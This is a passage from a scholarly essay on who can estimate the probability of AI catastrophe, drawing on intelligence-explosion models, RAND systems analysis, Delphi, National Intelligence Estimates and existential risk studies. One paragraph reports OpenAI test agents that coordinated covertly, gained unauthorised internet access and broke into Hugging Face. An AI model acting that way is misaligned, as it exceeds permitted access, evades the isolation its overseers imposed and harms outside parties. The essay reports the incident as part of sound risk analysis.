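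Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine the same idea more cautiously. The paper's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI systems speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. They report Anthropic's figures, which show AI systems' share of the company's approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

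To estimate whether full automation would cause an explosion, they use a model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much progress extra labour brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, better software amounts to more labour, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

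Averaging earlier estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But these estimates are rough, and in two of the three areas the 90% credible interval for λ divided by β extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. The calculation also ignores limits on computing power and data.

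A machine-learning researcher needs economics to judge even this component. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. Chan's co-authors include an economist, Anton Korinek, and a philosopher, Hilary Greaves.

Chan and colleagues describe automation as a possible trigger that would make three dangers worse, rather than as the deciding component in the strict sense. AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and a small lead could let one company or state escape the usual checks on its power. They call these effects uncertain and note that an explosion could also speed up safety research. They also say an explosion would make risks of advanced AI arrive sooner, which implies that some of the risk would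 remain without one. Clark's writing shows that someone can forecast the component without knowing what it means for the whole. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, but admits that he doesn't know how to make sense of what it would mean.

The same evidence bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In September 2025 they thought the AI community was nowhere close to AI systems that improve themselves. A year later, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved, though they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence. Not everyone sees the trend as the start of a feedback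 loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see AI tools in research as mundane, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to fit with the claim about control. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents, AI systems that act on their own, to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI isolated the agents carelessly and that better engineering can fix this. But they also hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, and this incident happened during OpenAI's own tests.

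### Choosing one's own field

Several of these positions fit the suspicion that people choose the part they know best as the deciding one. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent years on alignment, LeCun has spent his career on neural networks, and some of Chan's co-authors work for companies that are automating AI research. A reviewer in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, predicted that "AI as normal technology" could become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks everywhere", whose own subjects matter most if institutions decide the outcome. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who expect advanced AI to dissolve human institutions, and Farrell is a political scientist.

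Narayanan and Kapoor are an exception, because they are computer scientists at Princeton but give the deciding role to laws, habits and organisations. In any case, a handful of prominent writers is too few to establish a tendency.

If specialists do tend to call their own field decisive, the explanation may be innocent. Someone who concludes that alignment decides humanity's future has a good reason to become an alignment researcher, so the belief may come before the career. Specialists may also see difficulties that outsiders miss. Either way, their choice of the deciding part is weaker evidence than it seems. If an alignment researcher would call alignment decisive whether or not it is, her saying so is no evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's choice is stronger evidence in this respect, because their training gave them no obvious reason to make it. But they now have other reasons to defend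 it, having renamed their newsletter after the idea and begun writing a book about it.

### Judging which part decides

The main objection to this view is that choosing the deciding component is already a judgment about the whole question. A specialist on C can estimate the probability of C, but her expertise doesn't cover the other two probabilities in the formula, which depend on what the rest of the world does if C is true and if it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares have to judge that no government or army could stop a misaligned superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor have to judge that no technical advance will get around the obstacles to adoption. In Ballantyne's terms, both pairs trespass on other fields when they argue that those fields don't matter.

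Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Alexander shows how little agreement there is about which part of the question is the deciding one. Alexander treats self-improving AI as a crux, a question whose answer would change his overall estimate, and was surprised that they hardly mentioned it. They replied that his cruxes are quite different from theirs. Researchers have tried to measure how much of such disagreement a single component explains, but a government can't settle which specialists to consult just by asking them.

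Defenders of the view can reply that judging whether C decides the question is easier than making a full estimate. Someone need only show that catastrophe is very likely if C is true and very unlikely if C is false, which doesn't require exact figures or an account of every way things could go. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that she will lose without predicting a single move.

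The reply works only if she can be confident of both claims. Suppose she is sure only that the probability of catastrophe is between 50% and 95% if C is true, and between 1% and 20% if C is false. If C has a 50% chance of being true, the total probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 26% to 58%.

Finding a component that rules out a route to catastrophe is easier than finding one that guarantees catastrophe. An argument like Carlsmith's fails if any of its premises is false, so a sceptic needs to be right about only one. Pessimists answer that there are many other routes, and they also raise this objection to multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps.

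A 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like*, gives a little evidence about which judgments are easy. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a very different view of how AI will change society, write in their guide that his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that most of his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction. He conceded the point. If this one forecaster is typical, technical specialists are most reliable about the probability of C and least reliable about the two probabilities that would make C decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that extinction is simpler to predict than people's reactions to chatbots, because a superintelligence would leave people little influence over the outcome. But that reply relies on Carlsmith's fifth premise, which spans the most fields.

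## The view that combining fields is a skill of its own

Anyone who picks out the deciding part of a composite question has to judge how the other parts depend on it. Some researchers think people can learn this kind of judgment without mastering each of the fields involved. If they are right, an expert on the probability of AI catastrophe needs to know what to ask machine-learning researchers, economists and political scientists, and how to combine their answers, but she need not be all three herself. An integrator is someone who claims to have this skill.

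### Integration as a field of expertise

Bammer has spent more than 20 years considering whether the skill of combining fields deserves its own discipline, which she calls Integration and Implementation Sciences (Bammer 2024). In *Expertise in research integration and implementation for tackling complex problems* (2020), she and a large group of co-authors argue that a team working on a complex social or environmental problem needs some members whose expertise is not about the problem itself.

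Their example is illegal drug use. Pharmacologists know what drugs do to the body, epidemiologists estimate how many people take them, and criminologists study the theft that follows. Drug users, police officers and treatment workers know things that the academics don't. Someone has to work out whose knowledge the team needs, see where the accounts conflict and decide how to deal with the conflicts.

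The first skill in combining fields is framing the problem in a way the whole team can share. For example, some people see drug use as a crime, others blame drug laws for most of the harm, and others think addiction is a brain disorder. A complex problem also has no natural boundaries, so an integrator has to help the team set artificial ones.

Combining fields also takes skill at drawing out what the specialists know. To do this, an integrator needs interactional expertise, which Collins and Evans define as the ability to understand a field and talk with its members without having trained in it. In one method that Bammer and her co-authors describe, each member of a team says why they think the problem exists. The group then compares these hypotheses and builds a simple model that accommodates them all.

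Specialists from different fields also have to understand one another's terms and assumptions. Bammer and her co-authors recommend a structured discussion in which researchers answer prompts from the philosophy of science, so that each learns what the others take for granted. Economists who read Carlsmith's second premise might need such a discussion, because he uses "incentives" in a sense few would expect.

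Finally, integrators need ways of handling what nobody knows. Some facts are unknown because nobody has funded the research, and others because research is almost impossible, as with the links between drug use, organised crime and the funding of terrorism. Using info-gap theory, for example, integrators start from the best available guesses, assume that these are substantially wrong, and work out how much the conclusion depends on the errors.

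Hoffmann, Deutsch and colleagues (2022), in *Integrate the integrators! A call for establishing academic careers for integration experts*, reach similar conclusions from a 47-person workshop they ran in Gothenburg in 2019. They list nine roles that integrators play, including translator, mediator and evaluator. One participant said that an integrator who knows nothing about the topic will fail, while one who is too close to it will not be open enough to other views. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that an integrator should have done research in some field, though not necessarily in any of the fields she is combining. They think this experience becomes expertise in integration with enough practice.

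The workshop's participants only had to be interested in the subject, and Bammer and her co-authors call for universities to create jobs for people like themselves. The workshop is good evidence of what integrators believe they do, but much weaker evidence that their answers are more accurate than other people's. Bammer and her co-authors admit that researchers lack evidence on how well most of the methods work. The successes they describe are mainly cases of influence. In one example, a team studied air pollution in Jakarta, and the provincial government used the research in a regulation on air quality. This shows that the team could persuade a government, but a team with a wrong estimate might do that too.

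### Why few people recognise it

Bammer and her co-authors identify three groups of researchers with expertise in integration. Some belong to communities formed around a particular approach, and the paper lists 24 of these, including action research, risk analysis and decision making under deep uncertainty. Others learn by working on one practical problem after another. A third group studies one element of the work, such as innovation or the different kinds of ignorance, often without any complex social problem in mind.

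These groups mostly work apart. Many of the co-authors did not know of each other's work until a conference in 2013, and they found it hard to put their own expertise into words. Universities make this harder by organising jobs and promotion by discipline. Hoffmann et al. report that colleagues often mistake integrators for administrators. One workshop participant described a career as an integrator as "academic suicide".

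Bammer and her co-authors want to collect the scattered methods in a shared "knowledge bank". *Should we discipline interdisciplinarity* proposes a discipline modelled on statistics, whose members would work inside other researchers' teams. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that integrators with their own departments might withdraw into them and lose touch with the fields they are supposed to connect, and that other team members might leave all the integrating to the integrator.

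The comparison with statistics also shows a weakness in this view. A statistician can often prove how frequently a method will mislead its users, but nobody can yet say how often a person skilled at combining fields will draw the wrong conclusion from what accurate specialists say. For evidence on that, we have to look at people who combined fields for a living and whose conclusions others could examine.

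### Wohlstetter's study of air bases

Bammer's 24 approaches include systems thinking, a broad family in which she and her co-authors place systems analysis. Researchers developed systems analysis after the Second World War at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. According to Hitch (1955), in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, every such analysis has five elements:

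- an objective;
- alternative ways of achieving it;
- the cost of each alternative, in money or other resources;
- a model, meaning a set of equations or a logical framework that shows how all these depend on one another;
- a criterion for choosing between the alternatives.

The best-known example is *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954). According to RAND, the work began in the summer of 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters. Albert Wohlstetter, who led it, had trained as a mathematical logician.

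The objective was to give the bomber force of 1956 to 1961 the greatest possible striking power. The Air Force planned to keep most of its roughly 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers with a radius of about 1,750 nautical miles, on 30 bases in the United States. Their targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from those bases, so the bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases when a war began.

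Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four broad alternatives. In two, bombers would operate from overseas bases throughout the war, with a different kind of base in each. In the other two, bombers would fly from the United States and refuel either in the air or on the ground during brief stops overseas.

To find the costs, they looked at the distances from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the airfields from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base close to the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but was easier to bomb. Bombers that could fly further without refuelling were larger, and their cost rose ever faster with range. Building in the Arctic could cost five times as much as elsewhere.

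The model combined these distances to estimate each system's cost and how many bombers it would lose in the air and on the ground. Its most important assumption was that the Soviet Union would attack American bombers during the war. A planner who ignored such attacks would have seen mainly the advantages of bases close to the targets.

The criterion was how much destruction each system could still inflict. Under the Air Force's plan, most of the bomber force would have suffered serious damage on the ground. Refuelling in the air made the force safer, but cost so much that total striking power fell drastically. The fourth system was preferred because its bombers would spend only a small fraction of their time on the exposed overseas bases.

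An aircraft designer could have estimated the cost of longer range, and an intelligence officer the reach of Soviet bombers, but neither could have worked out the best base system from that estimate alone, because the choice depended on how the two combined. Wohlstetter had access to people in most of the relevant fields. Colleagues supplied construction data, worked out flight paths through Soviet defences and advised him on air defence, and another RAND team independently confirmed his results on the vulnerability of bases in the United States. Hitch wrote that, in comparisons of this kind, some systems turned out to be two to five times as good as others that had enthusiastic advocates.

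Wohlstetter thought his main contribution lay elsewhere. In *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), he insists that systems analysis includes both building models and the harder work of framing questions that bear on real decisions. Framing such questions is the first skill on Bammer's list.

Framing a question also means deciding what to leave out, and two of RAND's best integrators disagreed about this. Wohlstetter and colleagues treated politics mainly as a limit on where the Air Force could put its bases. Since many countries might offer sites, they thought planners could choose between overseas and domestic systems by comparing costs and effectiveness. A year later, Hitch used this same choice as his example of a problem that analysts cannot separate from everything else. He wrote that overseas bases had political and strategic value that "we would be stupid to ignore".

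Hitch allowed analysts to study part of such a problem if they said frankly that they had left things out. Wohlstetter later did so in reply to a critic, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. He called overseas bases indispensable and said he had dealt with only one of their functions. The five elements included no rule for deciding what to leave out.

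### Combining experts when nobody is expert on the whole

Hitch agreed with the view that nobody is an expert on the whole of a question like this. He wrote that a typical systems analysis depends on several technologies, on military operations on both sides, and on economics, politics and strategy, and that nobody is an expert in more than one or two of these. He concluded that nobody's unsupported intuition about the whole deserves trust.

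Hitch thought systems analysis could still help decision-makers, because it gives specialists a framework in which each can judge the part she knows. Someone has to design the framework and interpret the results, and he admitted that there are no real experts at that either. But he claimed that designing an analysis takes less expertise than guessing the right answer without one.

Hitch supported this with a RAND study of air defence. The Air Force had given some of its interceptors, the fighters that attack incoming bombers, enough weapons for each to have a 50% chance of destroying its target. Experienced officers thought this was very good, because no fighter had done as well in the Second World War. But buying an interceptor and getting it into position cost so much that extra weapons added little to the total. They would let the defence destroy nearly 50% more bombers, while their weight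 would reduce each aircraft's performance by about 5%. Hitch was sure that some officers had worked this out in their heads. The Air Force changed its policy only after it saw the analysis.

Broader questions are much harder to analyse. If an analyst considers ten variables and gives each only two values, she has more than 1,000 cases to compare. With four values each, she has more than a million. She has to decide which variables to drop, and Hitch said analysts do this mostly by "sheer judgment". He thought most analyses that go wrong do so here.

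If an analyst makes ten independent guesses, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6%. Hitch therefore advised analysts to look for an option that does well in almost all circumstances, rather than plan for the single most likely future. If no such option exists, they should work out what it would cost to insure against the worst circumstances. For instance, an air force that might lose its overseas bases could buy some very long-range bombers.

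Wohlstetter asked which bombers would survive and reach their targets if war came, so his comparison did not require a probability of war. This is the kind of conditional question that Ballantyne recommends to specialists. An integrator could do the same for AI by comparing safety measures on the assumption that some AI systems will try to escape control. That might be more useful to a government than a p(doom), but it wouldn't provide one. Researchers who want a probability of nuclear war have to combine several methods, and a book published by Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, calls for "the art and science of knowledge integration" to do it.

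Hitch wrote that systems analysts had done well with narrow problems, but that the case for using analysis on broad ones was "comparatively unproved".

### The first Delphi experiment

RAND also looked for ways to get an estimate from specialists when no model could produce one. Early on, some of its researchers studied how to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters, which anyone can check within a day. The method that followed became known as Delphi.

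Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describe an experiment they had carried out about ten years earlier. They recruited four economists, a specialist in how buildings and equipment withstand bombing, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Each imagined being a Soviet planner choosing targets in American industry, and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount.

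The seven experts filled in a series of questionnaires instead of meeting to discuss the question. Between rounds, the researchers passed on information and considerations that others had raised, without saying whose they were. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the final ones from about 170 to 360.

Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports this narrowing in most of RAND's later experiments too. But experts' answers can converge without becoming more accurate. Nobody could check the number of bombs, and the experts' later answers were no longer independent. RAND also published a severe review of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated" and found considerable evidence that the answers of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable.

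Helmer also gave a philosophical defence of relying on experts, in a 1959 paper on the "inexact sciences" with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. They argued that in fields such as economics and political science, generalisations have exceptions and much of the relevant knowledge has never been written down as theory. Someone with long experience can use this unwritten knowledge to make predictions that she could not derive from stated laws. They thought it rational to rely on her judgment if she has a good record of predictions and does better than an ordinary person would.

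This is a plausible account of how an integrator draws a single estimate from several fields. It also sets a test that writers on AI catastrophe can't yet pass on their main subject. They can build a record only on other questions, which is the purpose of forecasting tournaments.

Helmer thought that specialists could learn to do some of the integrating themselves, and he favoured games in which they play governments and other decision-makers. In a passage from his 1967 paper, quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, he wrote that a player who faces an intelligent opponent has to consider many things outside his specialty, however narrow it is. If games can reliably teach specialists to integrate, a team may need good exercises more than it needs a professional integrator.

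### Critics and defenders of systems analysis

Some of the most detailed criticism of systems analysis came from inside RAND. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis* (1966), Edward Quade, a mathematician there, distinguished two kinds of pitfalls. Some come from the problem, such as the difficulty of measuring success or of including things that no one can quantify. Others come from the analyst, who may be biased or spend too little time formulating the question.

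Quade extended the list in *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968). He wrote that analysts cling to cherished beliefs, concentrate on the model and neglect the question, and study statistical uncertainty while ignoring larger unknowns. They may also let the model take the place of the person who has to decide. Quade thought even the best analyst would face some limits, because every analysis is incomplete and nobody has a satisfactory way to predict the future. Even so, he and Boucher wrote in the preface that systems analysis gives more reliable results than any of its alternatives.

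Several of these errors could affect an estimate of AI catastrophe. For example, Carlsmith's range of totals reflects uncertainty about his six probabilities, but it doesn't show how much the result would change with different premises.

The sociologist Ida Hoos made a broader attack in her 1972 book *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*. In the 1960s, governments began to apply methods from defence and aerospace to social problems. California, for instance, hired aerospace companies to study crime, transport and waste. Hoos argued that the analysts knew little about these subjects, left out what they could not measure, and made political choices look like scientific ones. She doubted that managing complex weapons projects qualified someone to manage any complex problem.

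Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked on systems analysis at the Pentagon under Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, defended it in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* They argued that a secretary of defense has to choose between the competing requests of the army, navy and air force whether or not anyone analyses them. A written analysis exposes its assumptions, so generals and civilians can both challenge them, but the secretary still has to use judgment. Enthoven and Smith also denied that military experience alone makes an officer an expert on how large a force the country needs.

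The two books disagree less than their tone suggests, because they are mostly about different subjects. Enthoven and Smith describe analysts who worked on defence for years, with military staffs ready to point out their mistakes. Hoos describes newcomers to crime and transport who brought the same methods. If both are right, the methods help integrators who immerse themselves in a subject, but give little help to general experts in integration who are new to it. This agrees with the psychologists' doubts about far transfer and counts against Bammer's strongest claim, that some integration expertise is relevant to any complex problem.

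### National Intelligence Estimates

Intelligence agencies have combined evidence from many fields since the 1940s. Their all-source analysts put together spies' reports, intercepted messages, satellite photographs and public information. The two traditions have occasionally met, as when the CIA's scientific staff borrowed RAND's method for *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971). But Treverton, who once chaired the council that produces America's joint intelligence estimates, has called himself hardly an expert on systems thinking and said that analysts would benefit from paying more explicit attention to it. His remark fits Bammer's complaint that communities of integrators know little about one another's work.

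A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as whether a country will build nuclear weapons. The senior officer responsible for the region or subject first agrees on a list of questions with the agencies. Analysts then write a draft, and in a step called coordination, agency representatives go through it together line by line. An agency that still disagrees can say so in the text or a footnote. The agency heads then approve the final version.

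Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, discovered that agreed wording could hide disagreement. In 1951, he and his colleagues agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent later told a State Department official that he put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the others who had approved the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

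Kent proposed that each phrase for probability stand for a range of numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, resisted. People who give a p(doom) avoid the ambiguity of such phrases by using numbers, but they still have to agree on what counts as doom.

The estimators could agree and still be wrong about the substance. On 19 September 1962, the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, since it had never placed such weapons outside its own territory and would see the risk. The first missiles had already reached the island, and an American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. John McCone, the head of the CIA, had suspected a nuclear deployment because he thought the Soviet air-defence missiles in Cuba must be there to protect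 something valuable. He was an engineer and businessman with no special training in Soviet politics. Kent later argued that his office had reasoned soundly and that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had misjudged the situation.

Kent's defence may be fair, but it should make anyone who estimates the probability of AI catastrophe uncomfortable. The outcome depends on governments, companies and possibly AI systems, any of which might also do something that experts consider a mistake. McCone's one correct suspicion isn't enough to show that he was better at combining fields.

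The estimate on Iraq in October 2002 went wrong in another way. The agencies produced it in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the Department of Energy, which employed centrifuge specialists, thought they probably were not. After the invasion in 2003, inspectors found neither stockpiles nor an active nuclear programme, and concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

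In this case the integrators had access to the right specialists and recorded the disagreement in the estimate, but still reached the wrong answer. The Department of Energy's specialists were right about the component, but the department wrongly accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which is much smaller than the CIA, dissented from the nuclear conclusion.

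### How accurate the analysts are

Two famous failures are poor evidence about analysts in general, because people write more about failed estimates than accurate ones. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports, comparing each forecast's numerical probability with what happened.

They measured calibration and discrimination, or how well analysts separate events that will happen from events that won't. Both were very good. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than their figures implied, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Few of their forecasts lay between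 40% and 60%, so they hadn't simply hedged.

These results are the best evidence in either precedent that people who combine many kinds of information can produce accurate probabilities. But Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with outsiders or narrower specialists answering the same questions, so we can't tell from their results how much the skill of combining added. The analysts also forecast events whose outcomes could soon be checked, so their accuracy is a weak guide to how well anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe.

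### Skill, organisation and access

An integrator's success may come from personal skill, from the way their organisation works, or from having good specialists to consult. The base study had all three. Wohlstetter asked a better question than the Air Force had, but he also had years to work on it and a second team to check part of it. We can't say how much of the result was due to his skill without comparable cases in which someone else had the same support.

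The difference between senior and junior analysts in Canada is a little more helpful, since both groups worked for the same government and presumably saw much the same information. Something that comes with experience seems to matter, which could be skill at integration or just more knowledge of the countries the analysts covered. Managers may also have promoted people who were already good at forecasting.

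The Iraq estimate shows that access to specialists isn't enough, but it doesn't settle whether the problem was a lack of skill at combining fields. Someone with more of that skill might have given more weight to the engineers on a question about tubes. An organisation could get the same result by allowing more than three weeks, or with a rule, such as requiring a written answer to any specialist who dissents on her own subject.

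Researchers could test for this skill directly by giving many would-be integrators the same reports from specialists, asking them all for probabilities, and checking whether the same people did best on successive sets of questions. If the questions covered several unrelated subjects, the test could also show whether the skill transfers, as Bammer believes, or depends on knowing the subject, as Hoos's examples suggest. Repeatedly doing best would be better evidence of the skill than a job title or a doctorate.

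## The view that existential risk studies is the discipline for the question

People learning to combine fields need teachers, and colleagues who can point out their mistakes. Some researchers think that existential risk studies, a young discipline, can provide both for questions about the survival of humanity. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some other permanent loss on a similar scale, so AI catastrophe is one of the discipline's main subjects. If the discipline does provide such teachers and colleagues, as other disciplines do, its members are strong candidates to be the experts on the whole question.

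### How the field arose

People worried about the end of humanity long before anyone studied it professionally. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the idea of extinction by natural causes to nineteenth-century writers such as Mary Shelley, whose novel *The Last Man* describes a worldwide plague. After the Second World War, scientists began to warn the public about dangers from their own fields. Some who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

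In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped these separate dangers under the name "existential risk", which he defined as a risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Other centres followed, including the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014.

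Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, each with its own definitions, values and methods:

- The first wave grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds.
- The second began after 2009 with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Many of them accept longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.
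- The third brought in ideas from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers study how damage spreads through connected systems, and they are less interested in ethics.

The waves overlap, and many scholars have worked in more than one.

By 2026 the field had lost FHI, its most influential centre, but it had a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk* (edited by Beard and colleagues, 2023), and a collection of its main papers, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (edited by Hobson and Beard, 2024). Governments had also taken up its subject. In 2024 RAND published an assessment of global catastrophic risks in response to a US law, and the United Nations' Pact for the Future mentioned existential risks.

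### What its members say it adds

In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that established communities already study particular dangers, but they think someone also has to work out which of these could become global and how they affect one another. Shahar Avin and co-authors, whose paper they introduce, say that single disciplines typically study individual scenarios and miss how they interact. Avin's group sorts catastrophes by the critical system they damage, how the damage spreads, and the failures that leave people unable to prevent or limit it.

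Work on solar geoengineering shows what existential risk studies can add. Governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and climate scientists can estimate the effect. Seth Baum and co-authors asked what would happen if society collapsed for an unrelated reason and the spraying stopped. The planet would warm rapidly when people were least able to cope. This question combines climate science with the study of societal collapse, and specialists in one would not normally study the other.

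Some researchers treat AI in the same way. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that current AI systems, which don't threaten humanity by themselves, could make nuclear war or a pandemic more dangerous by weakening computer security or increasing political tension. Carlsmith's six premises don't cover such effects.

At the start of the twentieth century, H. G. Wells proposed combining each science's predictions into a picture of the future as certain as the geologists' picture of the past. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh are much more modest, writing that researchers often don't know the nature of the risks, let alone their probabilities, and that new technology has made humanity's past survival a poor guide to its future. Currie has argued elsewhere that existential risk studies should be more exploratory than most sciences, because cautious methods work only when people have a rough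 idea of the solution. On this account, the field's members are the people who study the question as a whole, but nobody should yet expect a reliable probability from them.

### Agreed questions

Researchers in the field broadly agree on what they want to know, but less on how to define the field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) suggest using the wider term "global catastrophic risk", which also covers disasters that kill a large share of humanity but leave it able to recover, partly because writers also use "existential risk" for threats to a single patient or industry. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubt that anyone can set strict bounds on the field.

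Loose definitions lead researchers to misreport probabilities. Jehn and colleagues report that Carlsmith gives a 5% probability that AI "will extinguish humanity". His 5% was for a catastrophe in which people permanently lose power to AI systems, which they might survive. The nine authors, several of them from existential risk centres, overlooked the distinction between extinction and other existential catastrophes, which is central to the field.

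### Methods that can show someone wrong

The field can refute some claims about natural hazards by checking them against how long humans have survived. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If volcanoes, asteroids and other natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, its chance of lasting 3,000 centuries would be about one in ten trillion, so an estimate that high is almost certainly wrong. The argument needs care, because people can only look back on a past that they survived. Milan Ćirković, one of the field's early writers, has shown how this selection effect can bias estimates.

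Nobody can use the same argument for AI, because there is no long record of people living alongside machines more capable than themselves. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, compared the other methods. They judged each by its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easily researchers with few resources can use it, and how useful it is for communication and policy. They found no single best method, and they found that people in the field often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better applications exist.

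Existential risk studies has critics who can show that an estimate rests on bad reasoning. A researcher who corrected every fault they found would have a more defensible estimate, but she still couldn't check it against outcomes.

### Training, journals and outside critics

By 2018 there were courses or workshops on existential risk at Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Warwick and Harvard. No journal is devoted to the whole field. Articles on its foundations often appear in *Futures*, and those on AI in *AI & Society*. Much of the technical work on advanced AI appears on internet forums, where scholars searching academic databases won't find it.

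Jehn and colleagues searched one such database, OpenAlex, for documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and found 3,437. They linked documents that cite the same works, a technique called bibliographic coupling, and removed irrelevant groups, such as papers about the risks of an illness to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The number of documents published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and about a quarter concern AI.

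The clusters show how well the field combines its parts. The AI cluster overlaps most with the cluster of founding texts, probably because many early scholars were especially interested in AI. Jehn and colleagues recommend workshops to connect technical clusters such as AI with policy clusters such as governance. Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe requires that connection, because Carlsmith's fifth premise depends on both what AI systems can do and how governments and firms respond. Most research on nuclear war shares too few references with the field to appear in the clusters, though nuclear weapons inspired some of the field's first ideas.

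This method misses relevant research that doesn't use the field's terms. It also excluded about half the documents, including Carlsmith's report, because they shared too few references with the rest or because the database lacked their reference lists. A weak link in the data may therefore reflect citation habits more than what researchers have read.

Most people who read the field's work closely belong to it. About 60% of its publications come from authors in the United States and Britain. About 75% of its authors are men, judging by their first names, including all of the ten most prolific. A small group wrote most of the documents in the food security cluster and, to a lesser extent, the founding texts, though authorship in the AI cluster is less concentrated. The review also comes largely from inside the field, because its lead author works at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters,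 one of the field's main centres.

Some established scientists do take part in existential risk studies. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns*, Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, contributed to one of the Global Challenges Foundation's risk reports. His section covered the stability of the Earth system, his own subject.

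### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known criticism, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), also came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they published it. In a later version, revised as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that what they call the techno-utopian approach still dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being.

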